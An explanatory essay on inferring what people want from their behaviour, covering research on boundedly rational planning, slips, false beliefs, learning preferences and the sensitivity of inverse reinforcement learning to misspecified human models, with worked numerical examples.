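Leaving shallow planning out of a model of a person can reverse its conclusion about what they want, as a small puzzle shows. A player wants either a red gem or a yellow gem, and an onlooker thinks at first that the two are equally likely. The yellow gem lies in the open, while the red gem is behind two locked doors. The player has one single-use key, and two more keys are in a locked side room. Anyone who wants the red gem should therefore open the side room first. This player instead opens the first door to the red gem and gets stuck at the second.

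Suppose the onlooker uses the softmax rule with a scale of 1 and assumes everyone plans the whole route. To someone who wants the red gem, the side room is worth 6 and the other two options are worth 0, because neither leads to the gem. They would open the red door with probability 1 / (e^6 + 2), or 0.2 percent. To someone who wants the yellow gem, going straight to it is worth 8, and opening either door first is a detour that reduces the value to 6. They would open the red door with probability e^6 / (e^8 + 2e^6), or 10.7 percent. So the onlooker concludes that the player almost certainly wants the yellow gem.

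Another onlooker allows for players who look only a little way ahead. If such a player wants the red gem, the red door looks worth 6, because it is on the way, and the side room looks worth nothing. The verdict now depends on how common these players are (all the numbers are invented):

| Share of players who look only a little way ahead | Chance of opening the red door if they want red | Chance if they want yellow | Verdict |
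|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 10.7% | 98% yellow |
| One in ten | 10.2% | 10.7% | 51% yellow |
| Half | 49.9% | 10.7% | 82% red |

An onlooker who allowed for false beliefs but not for shallow planning might conclude that the player thought one key would open both doors. This onlooker would be right about the gem but would mistake a failure to think ahead for a false belief.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan in this limited way. The modeled person considers a limited number of moves, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. The limit varies at random, with very short and very long plans both unlikely. Eight people watched ten players in puzzles like this one and judged which gem each player wanted. The model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with their judgments,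 compared with 0.51 for an older method that assumes full planning with random noise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the model on players whose real goals they knew, which is a better test than checking whether it agrees with other onlookers. Three quarters of the way through each attempt, the model's top guess was right for 79 percent of the gem puzzles that five real people played (chance was 33 percent). In another game, in which players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it was right 73 percent of the time (chance was 20 percent). But accuracy still depended on whether the model was right about how players planned. In the word game, accuracy was 87 percent for simulated players who planned as the model assumed, and 43 percent for those who judged their progress by a much cruder rule.

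*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake: slips, in which a player makes a move she didn't plan, and mix-ups about the goal, such as a misspelling. In one of the paper's puzzles, a player wasted a key and locked herself out of reach of the red gem. As soon as she opened the first door, the 18 people watching became confident that she wanted the red gem, and the new model also gave it a high probability. The older method shifted toward the yellow gem, because she could still get it.

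In the word game, a player who wanted to spell "pear" stacked "paer". The 27 people watching realized she meant "pear", but the older method favored "reap" because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer" than "pear" does. Moving the blocks one at a time onto a new pile reverses their order and spells "reap". Across all the examples, the new model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 for gems and 0.86 for words.

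The new model wasn't always better. Simpler models did slightly better on slips in the gem puzzles, and the older method did well on planning mistakes in the word game, probably because players could undo them in one or two moves. Leaving a cause of mistakes out of the model seems to do little harm if its effects are small enough to look like noise. People can also infer someone's goal correctly without knowing what mistake that person made. Participants identified slips only 20 percent of the time when Alanqary and colleagues asked them to describe mistakes in the word game.

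### Learning people's mistakes from data

If nobody can list every mistake that people make, researchers could try training a computer to learn how people plan from examples. Shah and colleagues tested this on twelve types of simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some were impatient, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some also chose partly at random. The researchers measured the percentage of the available reward that someone could collect by acting on the computer's estimate of what the simulated person wanted.

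A method that assumed everyone chose perfectly scored 67 percent on average, and one that assumed softmax noise scored 80 percent. One learning method learned how people plan from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used this to infer the rewards in 1,000 others, scoring 90 percent. Another had no known rewards, but started from a model of good planning and adjusted it to fit people's behavior, scoring 86 percent. Both learning methods assume that a person plans the same way on every grid. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption for real people, who may have different habits for different tasks.

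They were still rather pessimistic overall, because the neural network that learned to plan was less precise than an exact planning formula. For people who made no mistakes, the exact formula scored 98 percent and the learning methods scored about 87. But the formula scored only 9 percent for people whose only fault was random noise, and it averaged 72 percent over all twelve types of people, so the learning methods look better when the observer doesn't know which type a person is.

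An appendix contains what may be the most important result for anyone checking such a model. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted people's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. These are the figures for people who made no mistakes:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Available reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning formula | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planning, starting from good planning | 63.6% | 88.5% |
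| Learned planning, starting from nothing | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method that best predicted people's moves had learned almost nothing about what they wanted. It could combine almost any rewards with almost any way of planning, so it could predict their moves using the wrong rewards. The exact formula's low figure is partly due to grids on which several moves were equally good. Even so, successful prediction clearly doesn't show that a model has the person's values right.

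### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone may also choose oddly because she doesn't yet know her own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries many kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers best. If she watched three documentaries in a week early on, a recommendation system that assumed she already knew her tastes would wrongly infer that she loved documentaries.

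Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that, as she learns, her average loss per choice shrinks toward zero, compared with always choosing the best kind of film. A system can then do well just by recommending whatever she chose last time. If her total loss over *T* choices is at most f(*T*), the system's total loss is at most 1 + f(*T*). For instance, if she loses 20 points over 400 evenings, the system loses at most 21, or about 0.05 an evening.

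But they also prove that no system is guaranteed to learn how much she likes everything else. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may never watch another comedy, and her choices then look the same whether she finds comedies nearly as good or can't stand them, which matters if the thrillers run out. The system can do better if she keeps choosing by the softmax rule as her estimates improve, because she will then still watch some comedies, and more of them the more she likes them.

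### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will ever be perfect. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that whether a small error in the model causes only a small error about what the person wants depends on the kind of error. The softmax model can have the wrong figure for how reliably people choose and still rank every way of behaving as the person would, but a model that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no errors.

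Neither model is safe if it is wrong about what the person thinks her actions will lead to. To work out which rewards would explain her behavior, a program needs information about where each action leads. Without separate information about where she believes it leads, the program uses the real outcomes and so assumes that her beliefs are correct. Rawat and Rust describe a system that used 110 million trips to learn what Google Maps users want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. If some of those drivers avoided a road because they wrongly thought it was closed, a system that ignored their beliefs would tend to infer that they disliked something about the road, though it might still predict their routes very well.

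In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred rewards correctly rank every way of behaving, to 1, where they reverse the correct ranking. They prove that if the model is even slightly wrong about the person's beliefs or about how much she discounts the future, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of result to most models of behavior.

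A mistake this small can matter when the stakes are high. Gita can take a ferry or a bus. She thinks the ferry is on time on 50 percent of days, but the real figure is 51 percent. Being on time is worth *v* to her and being late is worth −*v*, so the ferry seems to be worth 0.5*v* − 0.5*v* = 0. The bus is worth 2 because it is comfortable, so she takes it. On the real odds, the ferry is worth 0.51*v* − 0.49*v* = 0.02*v*. If *v* is 10, that is 0.2, and she is right to take the bus. If *v* is 1,000, it is 20, and she would much rather take the ferry if she knew. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds will conclude in both cases that the bus suits her better.

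The theorem covers every possible set of wants, including those with enormous stakes that happen to cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such wants in advance might restore some guarantees, as long as this doesn't rule out the person's real wants.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that a tiny error about how someone behaves can produce a huge error about what she wants, but only if the error falls on exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. They then prove that, under an extra condition, the expected error is limited:

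E[(error in the inferred reward)²] ≤ (2/*c*) × (average difference between the person's real and assumed behavior)

Here *c* measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the observer moves away from the best-fitting reward, and the difference is the KL divergence. If a better model halves the difference, it also halves the limit. The condition roughly means that making something more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this plausible condition fails.

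They prove a similar limit for false beliefs, but it is very loose. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit allows an error of 0.01 in the assumed beliefs to produce a difference in behavior of up to 8. If a person always takes the same action and the model expects her to choose among the four at random, the difference is only 1.4.

Their experiments are more encouraging. The researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers made the assumed model more like these players, the computer's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved. But the computer had to infer only the pad's location, and with so few possible wants, the cancelling stakes that cause trouble in Gita's case could not arise. The two groups' results are therefore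 compatible. An observer can probably tolerate a slightly wrong model when choosing among a few plausible goals, but not when almost any pattern of wants is possible.

### When the false belief is about the thing itself

More fundamentally, nearly all of these models assume that what a person wants for its own sake stays fixed. In them, a false belief can lead someone to choose the wrong means, but it can't be why they want something for its own sake. So they can represent Nadia, who wanted a tutor to get her daughter into a school, more easily than Daniel, who wanted Marcus as a friend because he wrongly thought Marcus was trustworthy.

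Suppose a program models Daniel as getting a reward of 8 from being friends with Marcus. It can represent mistakes about how to become friends, such as thinking that Marcus likes football. Correcting all of those mistakes leaves the reward at 8, so the program will seat Daniel next to Marcus at the office party. When Daniel hears about the gossip and stops inviting Marcus for drinks, the program has to conclude that he has given up hope of the friendship or that he was choosing at random.

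One remedy is to attach rewards to features instead of to particular people or things. Suppose trustworthiness is worth 6 to Daniel, a sense of humor 2, and an evening at home 4. Marcus is funny, and Daniel is 95 percent sure that he is trustworthy, so an evening with him looks worth 0.95 × 6 + 2 = 7.7. When Daniel learns that Marcus is not trustworthy, that value falls to 2, and Daniel stays at home. His behavior changes but the rewards don't, because the program now treats his mistake as a false belief about Marcus.

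This works only if the program uses the features that Daniel thinks Marcus has. If it uses Marcus's real features, it records Daniel as choosing a funny but untrustworthy man over an evening at home, and may infer that Daniel values a sense of humor at more than 4. So a program that describes rewards by features still has to model beliefs.

It can also make people too replaceable. By these figures, an evening with Owen, who is trustworthy but never jokes, is worth 6 to Daniel. But Daniel said that another trustworthy colleague couldn't take Marcus's place. To represent that, the program needs a combined feature, such as "is Marcus and is trustworthy", which is worth nothing if either part is missing. Both versions explain how Daniel treats Marcus, and only his response to someone like Owen would show which one is right.

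The person may also not have thought about the relevant feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study people who teach a robot by demonstration. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. The robot detects which features the teacher handled poorly, shows the teacher two routes that differ in those features, and asks which is better. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, this improved on a standard way of choosing them by up to 30.8 percent. Telling teachers which features to focus on also helped in a study with real users.

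An onlooker could ask Daniel a similar question, about two colleagues who differ only in whether they keep secrets. The question states the facts, so his false belief about Marcus can't affect his answer. But the onlooker has to think of secrets first, just as Merker and colleagues' robot starts with a list of possible features. Their method also assumes that teachers ignore every feature they weren't told to focus on, which could itself be a mistake about how people choose.

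Sometimes a feature is attractive only because of another false belief. Harold, the 70-year-old who saves harder than ever, might give a large weight to having money because he thinks it will make him happy. The program could replace "having money" with "being happy" and treat his desire for money as a mistake about means. But if it does this every time, it may end up with a list of little except happiness. The list would then reflect an assumed theory of what is good for people, when the program was supposed to find out what Harold wants.

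The model of people discovering their tastes partly drops the fixed-reward assumption. It allows the filmgoer to be wrong about what she will like, which resembles a misinformed intrinsic desire. But it assumes that her tastes already exist and that watching a film shows her how much she likes it. Daniel could enjoy Marcus's company for years without finding out about the gossip. Ingrid may have had no love of bees to discover when she bought her first hive, since keeping them may have created it.

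### Signs of a wrong model

A wrong model often makes surprising actions look rarer than they are. The observer who thinks that everyone knows what is in the glasses expects about 20 guests in every 1,000 to take the petrol. If one gin-lover in ten mistakes it for gin, about 114 will take it. A single surprise shows very little, but nearly six times as many as expected should make the observer suspicious. He could still make the numbers fit by deciding that far more people like petrol than he thought, so he also needs checks that don't depend on his model:

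| Sign | What may be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The person's errors lean in the same direction | The model is treating a false belief or a bias as random noise | See whether the errors average out over many attempts |
| The inferred wants change suddenly when the person learns a fact | The model has mistaken a belief for a want | Infer the wants separately from choices before and after the news |
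| The inferred wants drift over months | The person is still learning, or her tastes are changing | Compare early choices with late ones |
| The person seems to want something bizarre | The model has left out a kind of mistake | Offer the thing by itself, such as a night of writing with no deadline |
| A slightly different assumption reverses the verdict | The data say little without that assumption | Repeat the inference with several plausible beliefs and discount factors |
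| The model predicts well, but nobody has tested what it says about wants | It may combine the wrong wants with the wrong way of choosing | Try it on tasks where the goal is known |

What the person does next can help show which cause the model is missing. Alanqary and colleagues compare two people who leave home without their keys. One turns back after a single step, which looks like a slip. The other reaches the bus stop before turning back, and more likely failed to plan ahead. Someone with a false belief should change course on learning the relevant fact, but someone who gave in to temptation may have known all the facts already. Someone whose desire has changed may not turn back at all.

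These checks work best when the person eventually learns the truth. If Daniel never hears about the gossip, he will keep choosing Marcus's company, and a model in which he values the friendship for itself will predict his behavior well for years. An onlooker could discover the mistake only by knowing something about Marcus that Daniel's behavior can't reveal.
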